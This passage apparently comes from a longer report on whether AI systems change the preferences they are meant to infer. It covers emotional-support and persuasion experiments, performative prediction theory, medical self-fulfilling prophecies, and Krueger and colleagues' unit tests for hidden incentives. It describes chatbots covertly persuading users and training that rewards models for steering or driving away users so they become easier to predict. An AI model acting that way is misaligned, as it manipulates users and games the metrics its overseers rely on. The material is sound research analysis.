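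A much larger project, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), looked at whether an experience with AI changes what people choose next. It recruited 1,951 people for three studies. In all three studies, participants recalled a recent emotional experience, rated what they would expect from a human listener and from an AI, and picked the one they would rather talk to, which was all that Study 1 involved.

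In Studies 2 and 3, participants then had a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or a human, assigned at random regardless of which they had picked. They knew which one they were talking to. The human listeners were other participants, and the AI was GPT-4o in Study 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Study 3. Human and AI listeners received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. Afterward, participants said whether they would rather discuss their next significant emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger.

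In the final sample, 70.1% of the 529 people who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a human. The odds of choosing an AI were about 2.8 times as high among those who had talked to an AI.

Without random assignment, these figures would be weak evidence of influence because of self-selection. Most people who confide in chatbots already wanted to, and they would probably choose one again even if the conversation hadn't affected them. Random assignment gives both partners a similar mix of people who wanted an AI and people who wanted a human, so a later difference between the groups is good evidence of the conversations' effect. The effect also appeared among people who had made the same first choice. Those who had asked for a human were more likely to choose an AI next time if they had been assigned one, and those who had asked for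 an AI were more likely to choose a human if they had been assigned one.

The study also shows how self-selection can distort ratings. The AI clearly outscored human listeners only among people who had asked for it. In that group, those who got the AI were 1.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human. But the AI's messages to people who had asked for it scored no higher on empathy, as rated by a language model, than its messages to people who hadn't. A company that surveyed only its voluntary users would collect high scores that other people might not give.

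Everyone in Studies 2 and 3 had a conversation, so random assignment can't show how talking to either an AI or a human compares with having no conversation. Based on the group sizes, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had picked an AI at the outset. That share rose by only about two points in the AI group and fell by about 17 in the human group, so most of the gap seems to come from the conversations with humans. This before-and-after comparison is rougher than the randomized one, because the first question was about a conversation minutes away and the second was about some future experience. Still, it's hard to conclude from these numbers that a five-minute conversation with an AI won over many people.

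Assignment to a human or AI partner had some flaws. A technical error skewed it in part of Study 2, and people who waited more than three minutes for a human partner got the AI instead. The researchers also excluded more people from the human group than from the AI group because of failed or very short conversations. Including everyone who had a conversation with their assigned partner made little difference to the results.

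Participants in these studies made their second choice right after talking, so that choice could have reflected a passing mood. In a fourth study, run with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both a chatbot and a human.

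| Topics discussed | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 | Would choose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Across all participants, the changes were small, at 0.12 standard deviations in each direction, but the differences between topics were larger. Adjusted for starting preferences, the odds of choosing an AI on day 28 were 3.0 times as high in the group assigned personal topics as in the group assigned non-personal topics, and 2.3 times as high in the group that could discuss anything. Only the personal group had a significantly larger drop in choosing a human than the non-personal group.

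Everyone in this study used ChatGPT, so the comparison tests the effect of what people talked about, not the effect of using AI. The groups also differed noticeably on day one, which random assignment should make unlikely. Dropout may partly explain this, since 2,539 people had enrolled. Shi and colleagues asked people whom they would turn to but didn't record whom they did turn to. Despite these limits, the trial is good evidence that a month of personal conversations can shift a stated preference, and that a month of conversations about other things doesn't necessarily do so.

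### How large the changes are and how long they last

Persuasion experiments give the most precise measurements of how large these changes are, though most concern politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a test with real money, people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking with an AI than after a neutral chat, and 7 pence more after talking with a professional fundraiser.

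These effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had earlier found that 36–42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. An influence that loses most of its strength within a year may not transform anyone's outlook, but it can easily outlast a product test such as the A/B test of the short-video recommender described earlier, which ran for seven days.

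The best evidence for small effects comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

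The two findings are compatible, because a chatbot can be very persuasive when someone discusses a policy with it and still have little effect on people who rarely bring the policy up. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. In a forum post published the same month, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues that the striking laboratory results have no visible counterpart outside the lab.

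Researchers disagree about whether chatbots change people's opinions without being told to persuade. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that voice conversations did. But in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), only models told to argue for a side clearly changed opinions. For ordinary informational conversations, the estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

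These findings don't apply directly to a music app, which can put jazz on the home screen every day instead of waiting for it to come up. A listener also probably has fewer reasons to resist a song than a tax policy. Repetition might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, though Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations do so. The eight-week experiment is the closest test so far, and it gives little sign of a large cumulative effect, at least for political views and a topic that users had to bring up themselves.

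### Old statements that people still endorse

There is also evidence that preferences hold steady while people use AI much more. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 530 people from 52 countries who had written a few sentences in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave. When shown their statements in 2025, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Over the same two years, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%.

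This makes a complete change in what people want unlikely. But endorsing an old statement is a weak test of stability. Seeing their earlier words can anchor people's answers, much as a displayed star rating does, and most people like to think of themselves as consistent. The statements were also short, so someone who asked for honesty and kindness in 2023 could endorse both in 2025 even if they had come to want much more kindness when the two conflict.

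Other results from the study suggest some change. When offered the chance, 47% of participants edited their statement, though usually only a little. The share whose statements asked for personalized guidance rose from 42% to 50%. The study had no comparison group that avoided AI, so it can't separate the influence of chatbots from change that would have happened anyway. A stricter test would have people write a new statement before seeing the old one, or face the same concrete choices in both years.

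Behavior could change even if people's stated preferences stayed the same. In the same study, people talked with four models side by side. The model they rated highest was also the one they were willing to pay most for in 72% of cases. But measures of stated preference agreed with behavioral signals, such as which model a person wrote to first or most, only about 30–39% of the time. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both opinions and actions, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as showing that AI's effects on the two can be uncorrelated. We therefore can't infer from stable survey answers that clicking behavior is also stable, or from a changed click log that people would now give different answers.

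### Beliefs, habits, moods and values

When behavior does change, there is still the question of what changed in the person. Take the listener from earlier whose jazz picks rose from 73 in 100 to 90. Suppose that this listener wants a calm evening, values one at 4, and thinks jazz brings one about half the time. Jazz is then worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, pop is worth 1, and the Boltzmann formula with $\beta$ at 1 gives 73%. Any one of the following changes would raise it to 90%:

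| What changed | How it produces 90 jazz picks in 100 | What should undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | The listener now thinks jazz brings a calm evening 80% of the time, so jazz is worth 3.2 | Finding out that it doesn't |
| A habit | The listener lets jazz start automatically 63% of the time and chooses as before the rest of the time | Breaking the routine |
| A mood | A stressful month temporarily makes jazz worth 3.2 | Waiting |
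| A value | A calm evening is now worth 6.4 to the listener, so jazz is worth 3.2 | None of the above |

Only the last is a change in what the listener wants for its own sake. The first three can still matter a great deal, especially if the new belief is false or the listener would rather not have the habit. They call for different remedies, and a developer who sees only the log cannot tell which remedy to choose.

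Much of the evidence from experiments on people looks like a change in beliefs rather than values. After five minutes with an AI, participants in Shi and colleagues' study rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected (0.91 standard deviations). People who talked to a human stranger rated the stranger 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected. Someone who has always wanted a supportive, nonjudgmental listener would have good reason to choose differently after learning this, without any change in values.

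Factual claims may explain much of an AI's persuasiveness. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several ways for an AI to argue people out of conspiracy beliefs. Halving the length of its messages made no clear difference, and neither did announcing that it would try to persuade. Only removing the facts clearly changed the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell them apart, so an AI can change a person's belief without making it more accurate.

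Mood could explain any result that researchers measured within minutes, as in the first donation test and in Shi and colleagues' Studies 2 and 3. It is a less plausible explanation for the 1.9 points of opinion change that lasted for months. Habit could account for some of what happened over 28 days of daily chats. A change in values is the hardest of the four explanations to establish, because it requires ruling out the other three, and none of these experiments ruled out all three.

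If the developer refits the choice model to any of the four logs, the reward gap will be the same. The estimate will also keep predicting well as long as the belief goes uncorrected, the routine holds and the stressful month lasts.

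## Why a model that changed people can still pass behavioral tests

A news app has a model that predicts how often a particular reader clicks on the crime stories it shows her. She clicks on 40% of them, but the model wrongly predicts 70%. Because of this prediction, the app gives crime stories the best spot on the page, and she gets into the habit of reading them. Suppose that in each round her click rate moves 80% of the way from its previous value to the model's prediction. After the first round, it is

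$$0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.70 = 0.64$$

The developers retrain the model on these clicks, and it now predicts 0.64. Her click rate already equals the prediction, so it stays at 0.64, and the measured error is zero from this round on.

The model's predictions started out 30 percentage points too high. Developers who compare them only with clicks made after launch will instead see a gap of six points in the first round, between 70% and 64%, and no gap in the second. They may well conclude that the model learned quickly, even though it moved only six of the 30 points and the reader moved the other 24.

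A different first guess ends at a different value, also with zero error:

| First prediction | Click rate after one round | Prediction after retraining | Measured error from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 70% | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

All four models pass the same test. Only the one that started at 40% matches what the reader did before the app influenced her, and her later clicks can't show which one that is.

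Few real readers would move 80% of the way to a prediction, and the persuasion experiments suggest that lasting effects are often small. If she moved only 10% of the way, her rate after one round would be 43%. The retrained model would then be three points from her original rate instead of 24, but the measured error would still be zero.

### When the original taste survives

In this example, the reader's past click rates affect her next one only through the most recent rate, so each change becomes the new starting point. But suppose the prominent placement affects her clicks only while it lasts, and her underlying taste still favors a 40% rate. Her rate in each round is then 0.2 × 0.40 plus 0.8 times the latest prediction. The first round's rate is still 64%. The retrained model then predicts 59%, then 55%, and after ten retrainings 43%. Retraining now slowly corrects the original mistake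 because her original taste contributes to every new batch of data.

In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) developed a theory for cases in which people's behavior depends on their past behavior as well as on the latest model. The first crime-story rule is a version of one of their examples, in which people's behavior is a mixture of their old behavior and their response to the model. The researchers call a model and a pattern of behavior a stable pair if the behavior stays the same under the model and no other model fits it better. Under the first rule, every click rate from 0% to 100% forms a stable pair with the model that predicts it. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable pair, but only when the model's influence is weaker than in the crime-story example.

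After one round, the developers can't tell which rule the reader follows, since both predict a rate of 64%. If they keep retraining, a slow fall back toward 40% would suggest that her old taste is still there. A steady rate would be harder to interpret, because they would also see one if 64% had been right all along.

### Stable and optimal models

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern described the problem in 1928, arguing that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, a graph of one against the other must meet the line where they are equal, so at least one forecast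 will match the outcome it produces. They wanted to defend forecasting, but their result is also a warning for anyone testing an inferred reward, because a forecast that comes true after publication may not have been true before it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the modern theory, which Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and two colleagues founded in 2020. The theory assigns to each model $\theta$ an induced distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which is the data people produce once that model is in use. $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))$ is the average error of model $\theta$ on the data that model $\phi$ induces. There are then two ways to define a best model:

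$$\text{Stable:}\quad \theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})) \qquad\qquad \text{Optimal:}\quad \theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

A performatively stable model fits the data from its own deployment at least as well as any other model would. The optimal model, by contrast, is the one with the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data its own deployment would produce.

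In the second version of the crime-story example, the most accurate model nearly stops the reader from clicking on crime stories, even though her underlying taste hasn't changed. Each prediction is scored by its squared difference from what happens, with a click counted as 1 and no click as 0. The stable model predicts 40%, and its average error is 0.24 because someone who clicks four times in ten is hard to predict. The optimal model predicts 0%. An app that used it would bury the crime stories, so the reader's rate would fall to 8% and the average error would be only 0.08.

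Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can be accurate: learning, which means fitting people as they are now, and steering, which means moving them to where prediction is easier. On data from the reader at her original 40%, the model that predicts 0% has an error of 0.40, much worse than the stable model. Deploying it changes her behavior enough to reduce that error by 0.32. The next section discusses whether ordinary training rewards a system for steering.

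Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that, in general, neither stability nor optimality guarantees the other. Stability is much easier to check. Developers can deploy a model, collect data and see whether another model fits the data better. To check that a model is optimal, they would need to know how people would behave under every alternative model.

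### What stability leaves out

A model's stability depends only on how well it fits the data it induces, not on what people wanted before deployment or whether they are better off now. A model that predicts 64% for the crime reader may be stable whether she is happy with her new habit, regrets it or has never thought about it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

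Stability isn't a sign of harm, though, since a model that was right from the start and never influenced anyone would be stable too. It also helps developers, who no longer have to keep retraining the model to catch up with changes it caused.

Stricter tests of accuracy don't necessarily help. A model is calibrated if, for example, the outcomes it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Multicalibration requires this within many groups of people as well. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that developers can always efficiently find a model that passes such tests on data it influences, even if people respond abruptly to small changes in a prediction, though the model may have to choose its predictions partly at random.

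Perdomo then shows that a model can be well calibrated and still predict badly. Suppose people adjust their behavior to match a model's predictions almost exactly. If it predicts a probability of 50% or less, the true probability ends up one percentage point higher, and if it predicts more than 50%, one point lower. A model that switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% will be almost perfectly calibrated, because the two small errors cancel. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here, while a model that always predicted 0% would have an error of 0.01. An observer who saw only the data might conclude that the first model has no influence and that, in Perdomo's words, "It's just a great predictor."

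The model makes nearly the same prediction every time, so it explains none of the variation in what people do. Testing whether it can tell likely clickers from unlikely ones would reveal this. But such tests can miss other problems, as the medical examples below show.

### How often retraining settles down

Under the original 2020 theorem, repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure is well behaved, as squared error is in the crime-story example. In the example's second version, each retraining shrinks the gap to 80% of its previous size, so the model gets steadily closer to 40%.

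*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once a model's influence on the outcomes it predicts passes a threshold, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which researchers expect no efficient method. In other cases, no single stable model exists. Suppose everyone does the opposite of what a model predicts, so that the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. A model retrained only on the latest outcomes will switch between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

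*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids both problems by letting developers choose at random among several models. The result applies to "no regret" learning methods, whose average error over time is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If developers save the models that such a method produces and pick one at random for each prediction, the mixture is approximately stable, however people respond. In the example of people who do the opposite of what is predicted, retraining on all past outcomes produces models whose predictions settle near one half.

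Common training methods can arrive at predictions that fit the data their own models helped shape, even if those models changed people a great deal along the way. This is useful for engineers, but it makes a good fit less informative about people's original preferences. The theorem for gradient descent, the standard way to train models, assumes a convex error function, roughly one shaped like a single bowl. Large neural networks generally don't have one, so the theorem doesn't show that every commercial recommender will settle on such predictions.

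The number of deployments required is another obstacle. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform might release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their faster method needs exponentially fewer deployments than the earlier one as the required precision increases. But it still needs more deployments for models with more adjustable parameters, so it would be impractical for a recommender with millions of them.

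Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study systems that observe outcomes only for the people they accept, as when a lender sees repayments only from people who got a loan. They show that retraining only on these outcomes can push the model in the wrong direction and undermine the guarantee that retraining will reach a stable one. The news app has a similar problem because it can't observe clicks on stories it didn't show. Its model may therefore match every recorded click without being stable for the full range of stories.

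### When test users follow the model and everyone else resists

The theory so far concerns a model and the population it influences. Companies often test a new system on a small group first, and the results may not hold for everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) studies what happens when the sample, the wider population or both respond to the predictions.

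In the worst case, people in the sample move toward the model's predictions while the wider population moves away from them. Suppose the news app tries its 70% prediction on enthusiastic volunteers, whose click rate for crime stories rises from 40% to 64%. After retraining, the model correctly predicts 64% for this group. The company then releases it to all readers, who find the page lurid and start avoiding crime stories, so their click rate falls to 25%. The model's error is zero in the pilot but 39 points after release. Both groups started at 40%, so the company could have been misled even by a sample that perfectly represented readers' initial click rate.

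Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than on its sample. The limits get looser as more people in the sample change, so there is a trade-off between changing people and learning from them. The researchers illustrate this with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3%) had changed in at least one recorded characteristic. For a model retrained on the changed data, the limit on the extra error was about 0.30 on a logarithmic scale, with only 0.01 from ordinary sampling uncertainty and 0.29 from allowing for the 3% who had changed. A model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a total error of 0.69 on the same scale.

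A limit of 0.30 doesn't mean that the model would do that much worse. The calculation allows for very unfavorable responses, and nobody has shown that such responses are common. The researchers also had no record of caseworkers acting on real predictions, so the figures illustrate the method rather than measure how German job centers performed.

The first model, which developers fitted before anyone had responded to it, has the tightest guarantee of any model in the sequence. The later, influenced samples still help developers estimate how strongly the population will respond.

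### Medical models that make their own predictions come true

Medicine offers the clearest examples of a harmful model passing its tests, partly because there is less doubt about which outcomes are better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) begins with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients expected to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients it would help, while still treating patients who won't benefit.

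To see how this affects a test, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind:

| | Slow-growing tumors: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumors: alive at six months | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After the model, only slow-growing tumors treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

AUC, or "area under the curve", is a standard measure of discrimination, which is how well a model separates people who will have an outcome from people who won't. Here it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In this example, 20 more patients die within six months, but the AUC goes up because the patients given a worse prognosis now do even worse.

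van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens. They consider models that assign treatment to patients whose predicted probability of an outcome is above some threshold. If the treatment makes that outcome more likely for every kind of patient, discrimination will stay the same or improve after deployment. If it makes the outcome less likely for every kind of patient, discrimination will get worse. Whether patients are harmed is a separate matter. Harm occurs when the new policy takes away a treatment that was helping or introduces one that hurts.

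Only one group's treatment changes, so a wider gap between the groups means either that the better-off group improved or that the worse-off group declined. Someone who knows the earlier policy can tell which:

| Predicted outcome and new policy | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival: treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
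| Desirable, such as survival: treat patients likely to have it | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack: treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack: treat patients likely to have it | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy model is in the first row. The last row includes a model used to direct a new preventive drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack. Suppose the drug cuts their risk from 30% to 15%, while an equally large low-risk group stays at 10%. The AUC falls from about 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its lower score would lose a tool that had helped prevent half of the heart attacks in the high-risk group.

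A good score before deployment doesn't rule out harm, because the conditions for harm don't depend on that score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments across a range of plausible values. They found harmful models that kept or improved their discrimination even when treatment effects weren't extreme and the two groups' responses didn't differ greatly. In some cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1. These experiments didn't use patient data, so they show that the problem can occur without unusual circumstances, but not how many hospitals have it.

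### Why calibration at two dates is different

A calibration test would have caught the radiotherapy model, which predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive six months, when only 20% did after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if the same model is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, then for each kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference to the outcome rate. A single prediction can't match both the old rate and the new one unless they are equal. The researchers conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

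This is consistent with Perdomo's result that a model can shape people's behavior and still be calibrated, because Perdomo's model has to be calibrated only on the data it induces. Similarly, the crime-story model's prediction of 64% matches the reader's behavior after the app influenced her, but not her behavior before.

Retraining can therefore remove the warning. If the hospital refits its model to the new data, the model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors. They still won't get radiotherapy, 20% of them will survive, and the refitted model will be perfectly calibrated. Retraining can also hide a success. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a hospital might use a model to identify patients who are likely to be readmitted, then help them stay well. A model retrained on the good results could underestimate the risk for future patients who don't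 get that help.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a policy can also stop a hospital from learning. ECMO machines add oxygen to blood outside the body, and a hospital might withhold them from patients whose predicted chance of survival is under 10%. If a model puts stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure below that line, their survival may get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. The technology could later improve enough to save them, but the hospital wouldn't find out because it no longer uses ECMO on such patients. Similarly, an app that has stopped showing the jazz ballad collects no data on whether users would now like it.

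A prediction can help cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, which makes its influence hard to detect. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such predictions "operative", in contrast to "transformative" ones, which change the outcome. For example, doctors may withdraw treatment after a bleak prognosis, and the patient may die as a result, although the illness would have killed them anyway. The prognosis was right, but the death is poor evidence of that. Similarly, a music app may correctly estimate that a listener likes jazz and automatically start a track they would have picked themselves. Because the app started the track, the play does little to confirm the estimate.

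The theorems of van Amsterdam and colleagues rest on restrictive assumptions. Patients differ in one binary feature, such as fast or slow tumor growth, and treatment and outcome are also binary. Doctors treat everyone or no one before the model is deployed and only one of the two groups afterward, while the mix of patients stays the same. Most hospitals are more complicated, and the researchers leave such cases to future work. Their table is meant for working out afterward whether a hospital may have done harm by deploying a model without proper testing, and they don't recommend it for routinely evaluating new models.

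### What a change in accuracy says about inferred values

The medical table can't be applied directly to an app that infers what people value, because using the table requires knowing whether the predicted outcome is desirable. Nearly everyone agrees that surviving six months is better than dying, but clicking on a crime story is neither good nor bad in itself. Whether the reader is better off clicking depends on what she values, which is what the app is meant to infer. Apps also rarely have an earlier policy as simple as showing a story to everyone or to no one.

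A rise in accuracy can therefore come from learning, shaping or both, and the size of the improvement doesn't show which. In the crime-story example, the measured error disappeared mostly because the reader had changed to match the model.

Falling accuracy is equally ambiguous. Suppose the reader, now at 64%, tells the app she wants to read fewer crime stories. The app suggests other stories and asks her once a week whether she still wants the change. Her rate falls to 20%, and the old model is wrong by 44 points, its largest error so far, because the app helped her reconsider. But the model would have been just as wrong if the app had annoyed her into avoiding crime stories, or if she had lost interest after a famous trial ended.

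Steady accuracy can be more informative if developers don't retrain the model. Suppose they fit it to readers' behavior before launch and find that, unchanged, it predicts equally well afterward for each kind of reader. The launch then probably did little to change the average behavior that the model predicts. This conclusion is weaker than the medical theorem, since similar readers may have changed in opposite directions, and other influences could have canceled the app's effect. The test also needs data from before the app had much influence, which an app that has been running for years may not have.

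Developers could also give influenced behavior less weight when they retrain. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests this for systems used to judge whether further treatment is pointless. In that setting, a decision to stop treatment can cause the death that seems to confirm the decision was right. The article presents this as a partial remedy because it leaves the system with less data to learn from. The most useful cases would be those where doctors had no access to the prediction or treated the patient despite it. For the news app, the equivalent would be similar readers who never saw the page that the 70% prediction produced. If they still clicked on 40% of crime stories, the developers would have a reason to doubt the 64%.

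## How training and model selection can reward shaping people

The news app in the crime-story example changed its reader by accident. Her click rate rose because the app's first prediction happened to be too high. A prediction that was too low would have pushed the rate down, and the process favored neither direction.

Training and model selection reward shaping people when models that change people in a certain way score better than models that don't, and the developers or their training software keep the best scorers. People then tend to change in whichever direction improves the score, and more training can push them further that way, even if nobody at the company intends it.

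### Predicting better or making people easier to predict

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies auto-induced distributional shift, meaning changes that a learning system's outputs cause in its own future data. If developers score a news recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, it can improve by learning more about its readers or by influencing them to behave more predictably, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. It could also improve its score by driving away unpredictable readers, even if nobody's interests changed.

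Suppose half of an app's readers click on 90% of the sports stories it shows them, and the other half click on 50%. A model that predicts both rates perfectly still has an average squared error of 0.09 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, or 0.17 overall. If the second half stop using the app, the overall error drops to 0.09, although the model has learned nothing new.

Some systems are meant to cause such a shift. When a collision alarm works well, drivers brake and the collisions it predicted don't happen. But the news recommender's developers wanted better predictions about the readers they already had.

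Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behavior would improve a learner's score. They call the incentive hidden if the training method wouldn't lead the learner to that behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited data and capacity, and revealed otherwise. Changing the training method can therefore produce a system that behaves very differently, even if developers score it the same way.

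### Unit tests for hidden incentives

A complicated recommender might not influence its users only because it had too little data to learn how. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tiny problems, which they call unit tests, where a learner would easily find the shortcut if its training method rewarded taking it.

In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for both. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an average squared error of 2 per step. The learner can lower this to about 1.25 by always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number, which adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the first.

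The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward at each step:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the current reward by 0.5 but reduces the next reward by 1. A program that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the program to maximize only its immediate reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperating is like changing a reader today to get more clicks tomorrow, which is the strategy the researchers wanted to keep hidden.

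Ordinary training passed both tests. In the first, gradient descent adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error. A high second prediction helps only at the next step, so gradient descent does not reinforce it and pulls it back toward zero.

Population-based training often failed. This method trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, overwrites the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as how fast each one learns. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 gets easier numbers, so it scores well and gets copied. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain such a learner, and with more frequent copying.

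Copying after every step could also cause failure, even though an investment then has no time to pay off before the next copy. The researchers suggest that the method also picks up a correlation between cooperating now and current reward, which tends to be higher because a program that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too.

A further experiment tested this explanation by using basic Q-learning without a population. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. Although the program was again set to consider only the immediate reward, it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This shows that telling a program to ignore the future isn't always enough, though it happened only from a specially chosen starting point and so doesn't show that Q-learning usually fails. A news app has a similar problem if it makes readers fond of crime stories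 and then mostly shows them those stories, because today's clicks come partly from its earlier influence.

### A remedy that worked only in the small tests

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. If one learner makes its environment easier, the next one to arrive benefits instead. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior, cooperation, to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying at every step, where cooperation still reached 20%.

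The researchers then simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrived, the recommender chose the top article, and the reader clicked on something. Readers always became more interested in the topic of the top article. They also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much that article interested them. Each of 20 recommenders had its own copy of the simulation and learned by gradient descent to predict clicks.

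With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but their readerships also changed faster and readers' interests moved further. After a few hundred steps, a typical readership consisted of a single type of reader. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only among recommenders with over 60% accuracy. Below that level it caused less, so a trial with a weak model could have missed the problem.

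Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in this simulation, and without population-based training it mostly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to this setting because the copies diverge, and what works for one readership may not work for the next.

The researchers programmed the readers in this simulation to change, so the finding concerns only how much the training method added. The results also depended on a roughly even mix of readers at the start, and on the readership changing faster than individual readers' interests.

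### Choosing the version that validates best

In the simulated recommender, population-based training only replaced less accurate learners with copies of more accurate ones. A company does something similar when it tests several versions of a model, launches the winner and builds the next versions from it. Picking the version that scores best in validation is a form of optimization, and it can select for influence on people even if the training of each version doesn't.

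Suppose the news company tries two versions on similar groups of readers, who all start out clicking on 40% of crime stories. Version A doesn't change their habits and predicts 40%, so its average squared error is 0.24. Version B happens to use a layout that gets readers hooked, and they soon click on 90% of crime stories. B's retrained model predicts 90% and its error is 0.09, so the company launches B.

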